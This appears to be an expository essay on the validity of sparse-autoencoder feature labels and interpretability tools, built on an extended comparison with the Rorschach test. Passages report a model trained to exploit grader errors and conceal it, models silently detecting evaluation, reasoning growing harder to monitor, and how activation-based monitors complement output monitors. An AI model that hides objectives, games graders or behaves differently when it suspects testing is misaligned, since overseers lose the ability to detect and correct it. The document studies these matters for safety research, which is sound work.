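So far, a good label has meant one that predicts when a feature fires. People often want to know what would change if they amplified or removed the feature, which is a separate prediction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, uses sentiment as an example. A feature may indicate whether a text is positive, or make the model's writing more positive when someone amplifies it, without playing any part in how the model determines sentiment.

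In *From Input to Output*, an agent finds out what activates a feature and writes a label for it. The agent then amplifies the feature in texts where it is already active, records which next tokens become more likely, and writes a second label for this effect. A third label explains how the two are connected.

Of 250 features, 215 had labels that passed the tests both for what the feature responds to and for the words it promotes. A language model, with the researchers reviewing its work, judged that the two labels differed in meaning for 70.7 per cent of these features. One feature responds to construction materials and promotes words such as "mortar" and "limestone", so a single label covers both. Another responds to tourism and promotes destination names such as Malibu and Puglia. A third responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", with no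 apparent connection.

Most of the mismatched pairs had different but related meanings, and these made up 63.7 per cent of all the features. This is not very surprising in a system trained to predict the next word, because a text about tourism is quite likely to name a destination soon. The exact percentage depends on how strictly one defines sameness, and someone else might have counted "tourism" and "Malibu" as the same. But a researcher who amplified the "tourism" feature to get more discussion of tourism might get a list of resorts instead.

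Effects also seem harder to describe than causes. The agent's output labels scored 67 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for an earlier method, on a measure that rises when labels cover promoted tokens and falls when they cover suppressed ones. The input and output measures are too different to compare directly, but when the researchers moved the agent to a different model, without the strategies it had saved from earlier features, it again scored lower on outputs (42 per cent) than on inputs (75 per cent).

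### Reading the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use no example texts at all. They work directly from a feature's encoder and decoder weights. Write *e* and *d* for these two lists, *W*(E) for the table of vectors the model uses to read each token, and *W*(U) for the table it uses to score each possible next token. Leaving out a rescaling step, the two calculations are

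*e* *W*(E)ᵀ and *d* *W*(U).

The first measures how strongly each input token tends to switch the feature on, and the second measures how much the feature promotes each output token.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top tokens look alike, have similar vectors and stand out clearly from the rest. By this definition, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models were semantic on the output side. In Llama-3.1-8B, hardly any early-layer features had a clear set of output tokens, but more than half of those in the last layer did. The pattern was reversed on the input side, so early-layer features mostly recognised tokens and late-layer features mostly predicted them.

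The definition is narrow. A feature that promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia" could fail to meet it because the names aren't spelled alike, although a person would easily see what they have in common. The proportions also depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting examples. The results therefore don't show that three-quarters of features have no meaning.

They then checked whether the weights predicted the effect of removing a feature. A model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and raising or lowering a token's logit by 1 multiplies or divides its odds against the others by about 2.7. Removing a semantic feature typically changed the logit of its top token by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing a comparable feature without clear tokens changed it by only 0.02 to 0.13. The tests used the prompt that activated each feature most, so the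 effects in ordinary text may well be smaller.

Other features appear to direct attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier words as it processes the current one. Some influence which earlier words the model draws on, and some influence how much attention a word receives. When Liu and Deng removed features identified from the weights as specialists in the first role, the relevant attention changed at least 43 times as much, at the median, as when they removed matched features. For specialists in the second role, it changed at least 9 times as much.

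A label based on top-activating text could accurately describe when a feature fires but omit the feature's effect on attention. Detection and fuzzing would not reveal the omission, because neither test changes the network.

### When an intervention finds nothing

A label can be right even if removing the feature changes nothing, because other features may carry the same information and make up for the loss. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that removing a single feature rarely changed a behaviour that the researchers already knew was tied to it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats removal as a test of whether a feature is necessary on a particular range of inputs, and amplification as a test of whether it is sufficient in a particular context, so a feature can pass one test and fail the other.

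Amplifying a feature enough to produce a visible effect can put the model in a state that ordinary text never causes, so the effect may be weak evidence of the feature's usual role. Amplification can also push the feature in the wrong direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a check in which a learned feature matched the true one but pointed the opposite way. The program pushed it as if the two were aligned, and the network cut off the resulting negative values. The measured effect was therefore exactly zero, which would have led anyone who trusted it to reject a correct match.

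Good scores for labels do not guarantee useful interventions either. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders on how interpretable their features were and how much steering improved when researchers selected the best features for it. The rank correlation between the two was about −.07, which is practically none. This result compares whole autoencoders, so it does not show whether the better-labelled features within one autoencoder are easier to use. *From Input to Output* suggests that labels can help if they describe a feature's effects, since choosing features by the paper's labels for both inputs and outputs gave better steering than choosing them by an output score alone.

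### Which labels deserve trust

Mihura and colleagues sorted Rorschach scores by kind and graded each kind on results from many studies. Nobody seems to have done the same for feature labels. Most of the findings about networks come from one team and a few models, and would not meet the standard Lilienfeld and colleagues set for projective scores.

Still, the evidence probably differs by kind of label in much the same way. It is strongest for labels that name particular words, whether the feature recognises those words or promotes them. Such labels are easy to test, and the weights can confirm some of them without any example texts. They are also the narrowest claims about a feature, and they describe some features well even in untrained networks. Labels for broader topics can predict firing quite accurately when someone has tested them on near misses. A label written only from activating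 text is a much less reliable guide to the feature's effect on the output.

The best-supported Rorschach scores mostly require only a short inference, from how people answer to how they think in everyday life. Evidence is inconsistent for the longer inference from seeing reflections in the inkblots to narcissism. To show that a feature that fires on the word "lie" also fires when the model is deceiving someone, researchers would need known cases of deception by the model and a much larger number of honest answers about lying.

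## Whether the reading adds anything to cheaper information

Suppose researchers showed that a "deception" feature fires when a model is deceiving someone. A company that already checks the model's answers would still want to know how many lies the feature catches that those checks miss. If it catches no additional lies, the label is correct but the company has no use for it.

This is a question of incremental validity. Hunsley and Meyer, in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, trace the idea to Lee Sechrest, who argued in 1963 that a test for practical use should at least improve on a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview, and preferably also on simpler and less expensive tests.

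### How a valid score can add nothing

Take a questionnaire whose correlation with some criterion is *r*(1), and an inkblot score whose correlation with the same criterion is *r*(2). Write *r*(12) for the correlation between the questionnaire and the score. If we combine the two with the best possible weights, the extra share of the criterion's variance that the inkblot score explains is

*ΔR*² = ( *r*(2) − *r*(1) *r*(12) )² / ( 1 − *r*(12)² ).

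Let *r*(1) be .50 and *r*(2) be .30. If the questionnaire and the inkblot score correlate at .60, the numerator is (.30 − .50 × .60)², which is zero. The inkblot score then predicts the criterion only through what it shares with the questionnaire. If the two measures are uncorrelated, the inkblot score explains another 9 per cent of the variance in the criterion, and combining them raises the correlation with the criterion from .50 to .58.

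This gives defenders of the Rorschach a good argument. Rorschach scores correlate only .08 on average with self-reports, so a questionnaire probably isn't already measuring whatever the valid scores measure. With *r*(12) at .08, the correlation in our example would rise from .50 to .56. Meyer (2000), in *Incremental Validity of the Rorschach Prognostic Rating Scale*, made this argument but added that it was a deduction whose value depended on data showing it to be true.

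### Psychologists with and without the Rorschach

The most direct data come from studies in which psychologists judged the same kind of case with different amounts of information. Lilienfeld and colleagues report that adding the Rorschach to demographic data, biographical information or the results of other tests almost never made the judgements more accurate, and in several studies made them less accurate.

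Some tests did better. Hunsley and Meyer describe a 1984 review by Howard Garb of 32 suitable studies. In these studies, biographical data, the MMPI questionnaire and neuropsychological tests all improved judgements in some settings, while results for the Rorschach were inconsistent. In one 1981 study, six hospital residents diagnosed 13 patients referred for neurological assessment, and were significantly more accurate when they also had the patient's MMPI results.

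Many of these studies are old, and Lilienfeld and colleagues concede that it is unclear how many used the Comprehensive System, which appeared in 1974. They therefore don't regard the results as definitive.

One study that did use it, by Whitehead in 1985, asked psychologists and advanced graduate students to tell patient groups apart, such as people with schizophrenia from people with bipolar disorder. On average, they were right 76 per cent of the time with the MMPI alone, 58 per cent with the Rorschach alone and 74 per cent with both, according to *Effective Use of Projective Techniques in Clinical Practice*, by Garb, Wood and colleagues.

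A drop of two points could easily be chance, but it is also what we might expect from people who give a weaker source a little too much weight. Suppose each test yields a simple verdict and the two tests make unrelated errors. They will then disagree in about 46 per cent of cases, and the MMPI will be right in 70 per cent of those. The best policy is to follow the MMPI every time, which makes the Rorschach verdict worthless even though it beats a coin. A psychologist who sided with the Rorschach in one disagreement out of nine would be right 74 per cent of the time. (Real psychologists see scores as well as verdicts, so a very skilled one might still gain something from an unusually strong Rorschach result.)

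Garb and colleagues conclude from such findings that weighing Rorschach results alongside everything else a psychologist knows, which textbooks recommend as a safeguard, can mislead. An invalid score that agrees with the other evidence will make a psychologist more confident for no good reason, and one that disagrees may undermine a correct conclusion. According to Garb (2005), research also contradicts many psychologists' belief that weak scores become much more valid when an expert combines them.

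They illustrate the danger with "Dr. B", a psychologist who had lost his licence for a year after a period of depression and heavy drinking. At the end of the year, his neuropsychological test results were entirely normal and his MMPI-2 was essentially normal. His Rorschach indicated severe psychopathology, and the state board continued to withhold his licence. It relented only after his lawyer submitted an affidavit on the Rorschach research. Garb had reviewed the testing for Dr. B's lawyer, so this is one side's account of one case, but it shows how a single extra test can outweigh two others that agree.

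### The few scores that helped

Psychologists may fail to use information that a formula could use. In statistical studies, researchers put the other data into an equation first, then add a Rorschach score and see whether the prediction improves.

A few Rorschach scores did add to what an interview or questionnaire provided. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite a study in which the Thought Disorder Index, which scores odd or illogical thinking in people's answers, improved predictions of later psychotic symptoms beyond a clinical interview. The Comprehensive System's Schizophrenia Index improved predictions of psychotic conditions beyond the MMPI. Its Depression Index also improved predictions of depression diagnoses beyond the MMPI by a statistically significant amount, but the correlation only rose from .33 to .35. This increased the variance explained from about 11 to 12 per cent, which hardly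 justifies a test that takes two or three hours.

The largest gain came from the Rorschach Prognostic Rating Scale, which is meant to predict how well people respond to treatment. Meyer pooled nine studies with 358 patients in total. After he controlled for intelligence scores, the Rorschach scale had an incremental correlation of .36 with outcome, which explained another 13 per cent of the variance. An MMPI scale designed for the same purpose had almost no relation to outcome.

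By 2000, this was the only one of these gains that independent researchers had replicated. Lilienfeld and colleagues still thought much of the research behind the scale was poor. Psychologists also have to score it with cumbersome rules from an older system that few still use. Neither this scale nor the Thought Disorder Index belongs to the Comprehensive System, so their success is little evidence for the scores that most American psychologists were using.

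The two sides sometimes disagreed about what the same data showed. Wood and others wrote that one of Meyer's datasets did not support the Rorschach's incremental validity over the MMPI-2. Meyer, in *On the Science of Rorschach Research*, replied that it did. In 2005 the board of the Society for Personality Assessment, in *The Status of the Rorschach in Clinical and Forensic Practice*, declared that some of the test's scores provide information unobtainable from other relevant tests or interviews. It also acknowledged that incremental validity is understudied throughout psychological and medical assessment. De Ruiter and colleagues say that individual studies have since found that scores in R-PAS improve on self-report alone.

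Some Rorschach scores do seem to add information, mostly those that measure disordered thinking and perception. For nearly all the others, the critics complained in 2000 that nobody had shown a gain, and that in most cases nobody had looked for one.

### Pictures with and without a heat map

Someone looking at a saliency map can also use the image and the network's answer. Even an accurate map adds nothing if people could have guessed from these alone which part of the image the answer depended on, such as the dog in a photo the network labeled "dog".

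In an early experiment, reported in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2018), Kim and colleagues trained networks on photographs with captions written on them, so that they knew whether each network relied more on the picture or the caption. Fifty people recruited online then judged from saliency maps which the network relied on more. They were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

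Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's answers to new cases. They compared five methods on text and tables, and only two showed clear benefits. One estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, and it helped with tables. The other is based on similar examples, and it helped people predict how the answer would change when the input changed. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them. The design is right for this question because it measures what people could predict without the explanation, although the study did not test heat maps over photographs.

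A year later, in *The Effectiveness of Feature Attribution Methods and Its Correlation with Automatic Evaluation Scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen tested heat maps on 320 lay people and 11 experts, who had to decide whether to accept a network's classification of a photograph. They found the maps no more useful than the most similar photographs from the training data. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people working with the network and its maps did worse than the network alone.

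The most informative results come from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), because it tested heat maps on three different image tasks. Its 1,150 participants studied a network's decisions, with or without the maps, and then predicted its decisions on new images. The maps helped when the network used a misleading background to tell huskies from wolves, and when it classified leaves by details that most people would not have thought of. They did not help people predict the network's mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

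A likely reason is that a heat map shows which part of the image the network used. When the network uses the snow instead of the wolf, the map reveals the error. When it mistakes one object for another, it is often using the right part of the image, so the map only confirms what the viewer would have assumed.

That would also explain part of the result in Adebayo and colleagues' *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks to rely on irrelevant cues, then tested whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know the cue. The explanations mostly did not, especially when the cue was something like a blurred background, which has no distinctive place in the image. Some maps also suggested that a network relied on a cue when it did not. This is a worse failing than the insensitivity to random weights that Adebayo's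 earlier test exposed in some methods, because it can lead someone to try to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

Medicine offers a particularly clear comparison, because clinicians can see the AI's answer either with or without the map. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. Their accuracy relative to working without AI, which was 73.0 per cent, changed as follows:

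| | AI's answer alone | AI's answer with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Adding the map to the ordinary AI's answer gained clinicians about 1.5 points over the answer alone. With the biased AI, the map recovered only about two of the eleven points the clinicians had lost, and this difference was not statistically significant. Catching a biased model is one of the main reasons people give for showing clinicians a map.

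### Features against simpler tools

The simpler alternative to a sparse autoencoder is usually a linear probe, which uses labelled examples, such as requests marked harmful or harmless, to learn how to weight the model's activity. The probe doesn't need the autoencoder's features or descriptions of them.

There is a good reason to expect strong competition from probes. An autoencoder computes its list of feature strengths, *z*, from the model's activity, *h*, so *z* cannot contain any information that *h* lacks. It usually contains less, because

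*h* = *Dz* + *ε*,

where *ε* is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A probe on *h* can use *ε*, and a classifier that sees only *z* cannot. If features help, it must be because they make the relevant information easier to find, for example when there are only a few labelled examples to learn from.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for such an advantage in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They tested classifiers on 113 datasets and under four difficult conditions: too little data, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Feature-based classifiers sometimes did better than ordinary ones on individual datasets. But when the researchers added them to a set of ordinary classifiers and chose the best one for each dataset, the results were not consistently better than with the ordinary classifiers alone.

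This is the same design as adding the Rorschach to the MMPI. It is fairer than comparing two methods head to head, because features could have done worse than the other methods on most tasks and still have improved the toolkit by doing better where those methods failed. The researchers also tried features on tasks where features had looked more promising, such as finding spurious correlations and mislabelled data, and got similar results with simple methods.

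Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about a practical task, detecting harmful intent. They reported in March 2025 that linear probes did almost perfectly, even on kinds of text the probes had not been trained on. Classifiers using a small number of sparse autoencoder features did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar text. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

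*AxBench* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, extended the comparison to steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activity. On two Gemma-2 models, asking for the desired subject in the prompt worked better than every method that altered the activity. For detecting a concept, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activity on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. They did worse than other steering methods as well as prompting, so their defenders cannot answer the result by arguing that steering has uses where a prompt does not, for example when a model might notice or resist the instruction.

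In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, described the DeepMind team's move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards solving particular problems and measuring progress empirically. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being evaluated, in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

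### Finding a problem that nobody had named

All these comparisons begin with a known target. To train a probe for harmful intent, someone must already suspect harmful intent and collect examples of it. The natural reply is that features can help researchers find targets they don't yet know about, as Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A researcher can browse thousands of labelled features and notice something nobody had thought to test for.

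Discovery is harder to score than detection, but auditing exercises come close to scoring it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

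This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much the features contributed. The successful teams also searched the training data and probed the model's behaviour, and any of these methods might have been enough. Measuring what the features added would require comparing teams that had the same access and other tools, but only some of which could see the features.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made a comparison closer to this for natural language autoencoders, tools that describe a model's activity in ordinary sentences. They gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the tool outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the training data. This matters for incremental validity because the training data may be the easiest place to look, but outside investigators often cannot see it.

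Some of the tool's other successes are weaker evidence. Its descriptions mention a user's gender or occupation when the conversation implies them, but a person reading the conversation could infer them too. The more valuable cases came from a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, which reading its answers would not have revealed. A fluent sentence about a hidden belief is easy to accept, so the audit findings needed independent confirmation, and the researchers confirmed them with other methods.

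Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested for this kind of information. They measured whether the descriptions reveal information the model holds but has not output, show that a hint led it to a wrong answer, or expose something it fabricated without any indication. Every score improved early in training, but further training made the tool worse on some tests. Training only for the closest reconstruction could therefore produce a poorer auditing tool.

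### Useful descriptions with false details

Training rewards a description when a second model can rebuild the original activity from it, even if the description doesn't explain that activity. Similarly, you can identify a hotel guest by room number without learning why the guest is in town. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection and considers what it means for safety checks.

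According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions also make verifiably false claims about the text the model has read, at a rate that does not fall with training. The paper still credits the method with producing output that people can read without examining top-activating examples, and with bringing up concepts that the researcher did not anticipate.

Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training went on, the descriptions became better guides to the model's behaviour but also made more claims that the context did not support. Chen attributes part of the problem to rewarding the reconstruction of a single activation. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, and another fits 0 half the time and −√2 or √2 a quarter of the time each. Both sets of activations have an average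 of 0 and a variance of 1, so the best single guess is 0 for both, with the same average squared error. The two descriptions therefore earn the same average reward, though they mean different things. A version that models the whole range of activations compatible with a description kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

A Rorschach assessment can likewise be informative overall but contain false statements that its reader can't easily identify. A false statement wastes some time for an investigator who checks every lead, but it is much more serious if a company acts on the description directly.

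### A cheaper source that may get worse

A tool's incremental validity depends on what other information is available, so it can change even when the tool does not. Lindsey gives this as one reason for Anthropic's new priorities. The easiest way to monitor a language model is to read its answers and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As written reasoning becomes less complete, an imperfect view of the model's internals becomes more useful.

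According to Lindsey, tools that translate activity into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A less reliable monitor can still be useful if it catches cases that another monitor misses. Suppose a monitor that reads the model's output catches 900 of 1,000 harmful actions, and one that reads its activity catches only 500. If the two miss unrelated cases, the second will catch about 50 of the 100 that the first missed. If its 500 are all among the 900, it adds only false alarms. Anthropic could find out which is closer to the truth by running both monitors on the same known cases and counting the ones that only the second caught.

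## Where the comparison with the inkblot test breaks down

Researchers can run a model on the same cases as often as they like, which they can't do with a patient. This makes it a simple experiment to count the harmful actions that each of two monitors catches. A trained network differs from a patient in several other ways, most of which help the researcher. Researchers already use some of these advantages routinely but have hardly begun to use others.

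### Material that comes from the unit

A unit's top-activating examples and visualisations depend on the unit, because a program selected or computed them from its activations, whereas the patient had no part in making the inkblots. A reader may still project something onto this material, but it contains information about the unit being labelled.

If 1 per cent of the snippets in a collection mention law, the chance that 20 picked at random would all mention it is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the reader would have accepted any of a million equally rare themes, the chance of finding one by accident would be no more than 10⁻³⁴. So if a unit's 20 strongest snippets are all about law, the theme is almost certainly not an illusion.

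This weakens the premise that the material is open to interpretation, and it leaves less room for expectation to influence the reading. Researchers use this advantage whenever they label a unit. But the calculation shows only that the unit's strongest responses have something to do with law. The invented unit from earlier would pass this test easily, although it fired on other subjects four-fifths of the time.

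### A criterion without error

There is no definitive measure of how narcissistic a person is. Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea of construct validity for such cases, in which no available criterion is fully valid. By contrast, a computer can calculate a unit's activation for any input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes observations of networks as exact and experiments on them as perfectly reproducible.

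If psychiatric diagnoses have a reliability of .60, even a perfect test will correlate with them at no more than about .77, so a test's defenders can blame some of its failures on the diagnoses. Defenders of feature labels can't blame the activations in this way, because an activation has a reliability of 1. Chen found that labels predicted activations with an average correlation of .331, which a defender could have blamed on the language model that made the predictions.

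An exact criterion weakens the premise that readings predict poorly, because researchers can find out which readings predict well and discard the rest. It also makes agreement between readers less important. Two people who disagree about whether a unit detects clocks or curves can show it a bare curve instead of asking a third person. Automatic labelling systems routinely test their labels against the criterion, though often on examples that make the test too easy. Researchers have run far fewer such tests on labels written by people.

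### Removing a feature and running the model again

Seeing explosions in an inkblot is supposed to indicate stress, but a psychologist cannot test this by removing only the person's stress and checking whether the person still sees explosions. Researchers can run this kind of test on a neural network by setting a feature to zero or amplifying it, then comparing the model's output before and after.

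Researchers can therefore also test a label against what the feature causes. This again bears on the premise about prediction. It could also weaken the premise that readings add little to information that is easier to get, since someone who only watches a model's outputs cannot tell which internal part produced them. Researchers who study how models work often use interventions, but the usual scores for labels do not involve any.

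### Unlimited retesting

Researchers can run a model with fixed weights on millions of inputs, and each run starts with no memory of the last, whereas a patient who retakes the Rorschach may remember the first session and may also have changed since then. If 20 per cent of a person's answers have some property, estimating that share from 20 answers gives a standard error of about 9 percentage points. For the same share of a unit's firings, a random sample of 10,000 would reduce the standard error to 0.4 points.

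More data can show whether a prediction failed by chance and how noisy a test is, though it cannot make a wrong label right. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard set of tests five times on the same sparse autoencoder, changing only the random choices within each test. The automatic score for labels averaged .839, with a standard deviation of .004, so a difference of less than about .016 between two single runs could be noise. One measure of how selectively features affect a classifier was much noisier, with a standard deviation almost a quarter as large as its average.

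Chanin also trained four similar autoencoder designs three times each. On several measures, a different design scored best in each round, so choosing one after a single round would have been largely a matter of luck. Researchers could therefore make more use of the advantage that retesting gives them.

A model that doesn't remember earlier tests may still detect that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 apparently did. Its behaviour in tests may then be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

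### Networks with planted features

Psychologists cannot create a person with no personality, or one whose traits they chose in advance. Researchers can create equivalent test cases for neural networks, which weakens the premise that people see meaning where there is nothing to find. Researchers can test a method on untrained networks to measure how often it gives false alarms, and on artificial data with planted features to measure how often it misses real ones.

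Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions. Every artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of them:

*x* = Σ *b*(*i*) *c*(*i*) *f*(*i*).

Here *f*(*i*) is a feature's direction, *b*(*i*) is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not, and *c*(*i*) is its strength. The researchers trained four kinds of autoencoder on these sums and gave each the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once. They looked for the learned direction closest to each true direction.

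In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. Three methods explained roughly 67 per cent of the variance in the data but recovered almost no true features. One of the three found close matches (a cosine similarity above .8) for only 3 of the 3,200 true features. The fourth method, TopK, which allows a fixed number of features to be active at a time, recovered 99.9 per cent of them.

In the more realistic version, some features were active in about one in 16 cases and others in one in 316,000. All four methods accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent.

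It may seem odd that an autoencoder could reconstruct so much from so few correct features. Part of the answer is how unevenly the features fired. Their frequencies covered 4.3 powers of ten and were spread evenly on that scale, so the most common share *q* of the features produced roughly

1 − 10^(−4.3*q*)

of all the firings. The most common 8 per cent produced about 55 per cent of them, and the most common 43 per cent produced almost 99 per cent. Since the methods recovered almost exclusively the most common features, the result is less alarming for features that fire all the time. It is worse news for anyone looking for rare ones. Half of the planted features fired less than once in 2,200 cases, and a feature connected with deception could easily be that rare in a real model.

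The planted features were also independent of each other, which real ones are not. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with 16,384 features, many of which tend to occur together or depend on others, as "golden retriever" depends on "dog". None of the autoencoders they tried recovered the features perfectly. They regard the test as a minimum standard because its data fit the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that each concept has its own direction. A method that fails even then is unlikely to work on a real model, but success is weaker evidence that it will. TopK also did best when Korznikov and colleagues tried their four methods on this test, but on a real language model it had no such advantage over versions of itself with randomised parts.

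Planted features are random directions with no meaning in words, so, as Chanin points out, researchers cannot use them to test automatic labelling. With planted features, they can check whether an autoencoder finds the right features, but not whether anyone interprets those features correctly. In its auditing exercise, Anthropic came closer by training a hidden objective into a language model, but this planted a behaviour rather than specific features, and nobody knew in advance which features it would produce.

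### "Fires on legal text" and "represents deception"

Exact activations can settle a claim about when a feature fires if people agree on how to describe the inputs. "Fires on legal text" is a narrow claim that can be tested this way. People may disagree about whether a tenancy dispute in a novel counts as legal text, but they can set such cases aside and test the label on the rest. "Represents deception" is a much broader claim, and people disagree about what it would mean for a model to deceive.

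Suppose a feature labelled "deception" fires on 50 of a model's answers. Forty of them contain a statement that the model identifies as false when asked directly. Of those 40, 15 also appear to be attempts to mislead the user, and the other 25 are fiction, jokes and role-play. If deception means saying what one otherwise treats as false, the label is right 80 per cent of the time. If it also requires an intention to mislead, the figure is 30 per cent. The activations are the same under both definitions, so measuring them more precisely would not help to choose between them.

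The criterion for "deception" is about as open to dispute as the criterion for a personality trait. Cronbach and Meehl thought that a trait gets its meaning from its connections with other things, and that psychologists should test many of those connections. Researchers can test a "deception" feature in the same way, by checking whether it fires when a model hides a mistake, whether removing it makes the model more truthful, and whether it stays inactive when the model is honestly wrong.

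If a feature passed all these tests, researchers would have strong grounds for the label. If it failed one, they could reject the label, but they could also decide that the test was based on the wrong idea of deception. Defenders of the Rorschach had a similar choice when its scores did not match what people said about themselves.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a common version of this problem, in which researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another. For example, they may show that they can work out a concept from a network's activity, then report that the network computes the concept. The advantages of studying networks answer much of the Rorschach critique for narrow labels, but they help broad labels only to the extent that someone has tied those labels to narrow claims and tested the claims.

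### One small network with 45,543 explanations

Even when people agree on what the words mean, several explanations of how a network works may fit all the evidence. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could, in principle, single out its value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of networks are identifiable.

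Researchers trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to examine every circuit, meaning every part that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that performed the task perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they listed the interpretations consistent with the activations, treating the units as logical steps such as AND and OR. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

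Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The unit computes OR if we count any activation above 0.25 as "on", and AND if we count only activations above 0.75. Even though we know every activation exactly, the function we attribute to the unit depends on which threshold we choose.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for the task and looking for units that might carry out their steps. To test each candidate, they replaced the units' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm's steps to units that passed this test perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

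These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because two explanations count as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different units. But when the researchers increased the size of each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though adding tasks beyond four did not clearly reduce it further. Large models learn far more tasks than that, so they may have fewer rival explanations, but nobody has shown that they do.

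The result is about how a network computes something, so it doesn't undermine the claim that unit 379 responds to a bare curve, which anyone can check by giving the network an image of one.

### Two routes to the same output

Interventions can also mislead when a network has more than one way to produce a behaviour. The Dead Salmons paper gives a minimal example. The input *X* is 0 or 1, two units *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output *Y* is 1 if either unit is 1. *Y* therefore always equals *X*.

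If a researcher removes *A* by setting it to 0, *B* still produces the right output, and removing only *B* changes nothing either. Someone who tested the units one at a time might conclude that neither matters, although removing both would fix the output at 0. Three explanations reproduce the network's normal behaviour perfectly: *A* produces the output, *B* does, or both do. A researcher who preferred the simplest explanation would reject the last one, which is correct, and could not use simplicity to choose between the other two.

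The researcher can settle the question with a different intervention, keeping *X* at 0 and forcing *A* to be 1. The output changes to 1, so *B* cannot be the only unit that affects it. Forcing *B* to be 1 instead shows the same for *A*, so only the explanation that includes both units fits the results.

The right experiment is easy to find here because we know how the network works. In a large model, a backup route may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which intervention would reveal it. The paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations that remain, which here would mean reporting that either unit is enough.

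### Features that change with the random seed

Unit 379 is part of InceptionV1, but a sparse autoencoder's features come from a second network, which starts training from random weights determined by a number called the seed. If a feature belongs to the model being studied and not just to one training run of the autoencoder, it should reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder with another seed.

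Many features do not recur when an autoencoder is retrained with a different random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, a language model, and found that only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that such a set of features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

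Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got a higher figure for GPT-2, an older and smaller model. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each, and counted a feature as reappearing if another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least .7. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but most features reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none.

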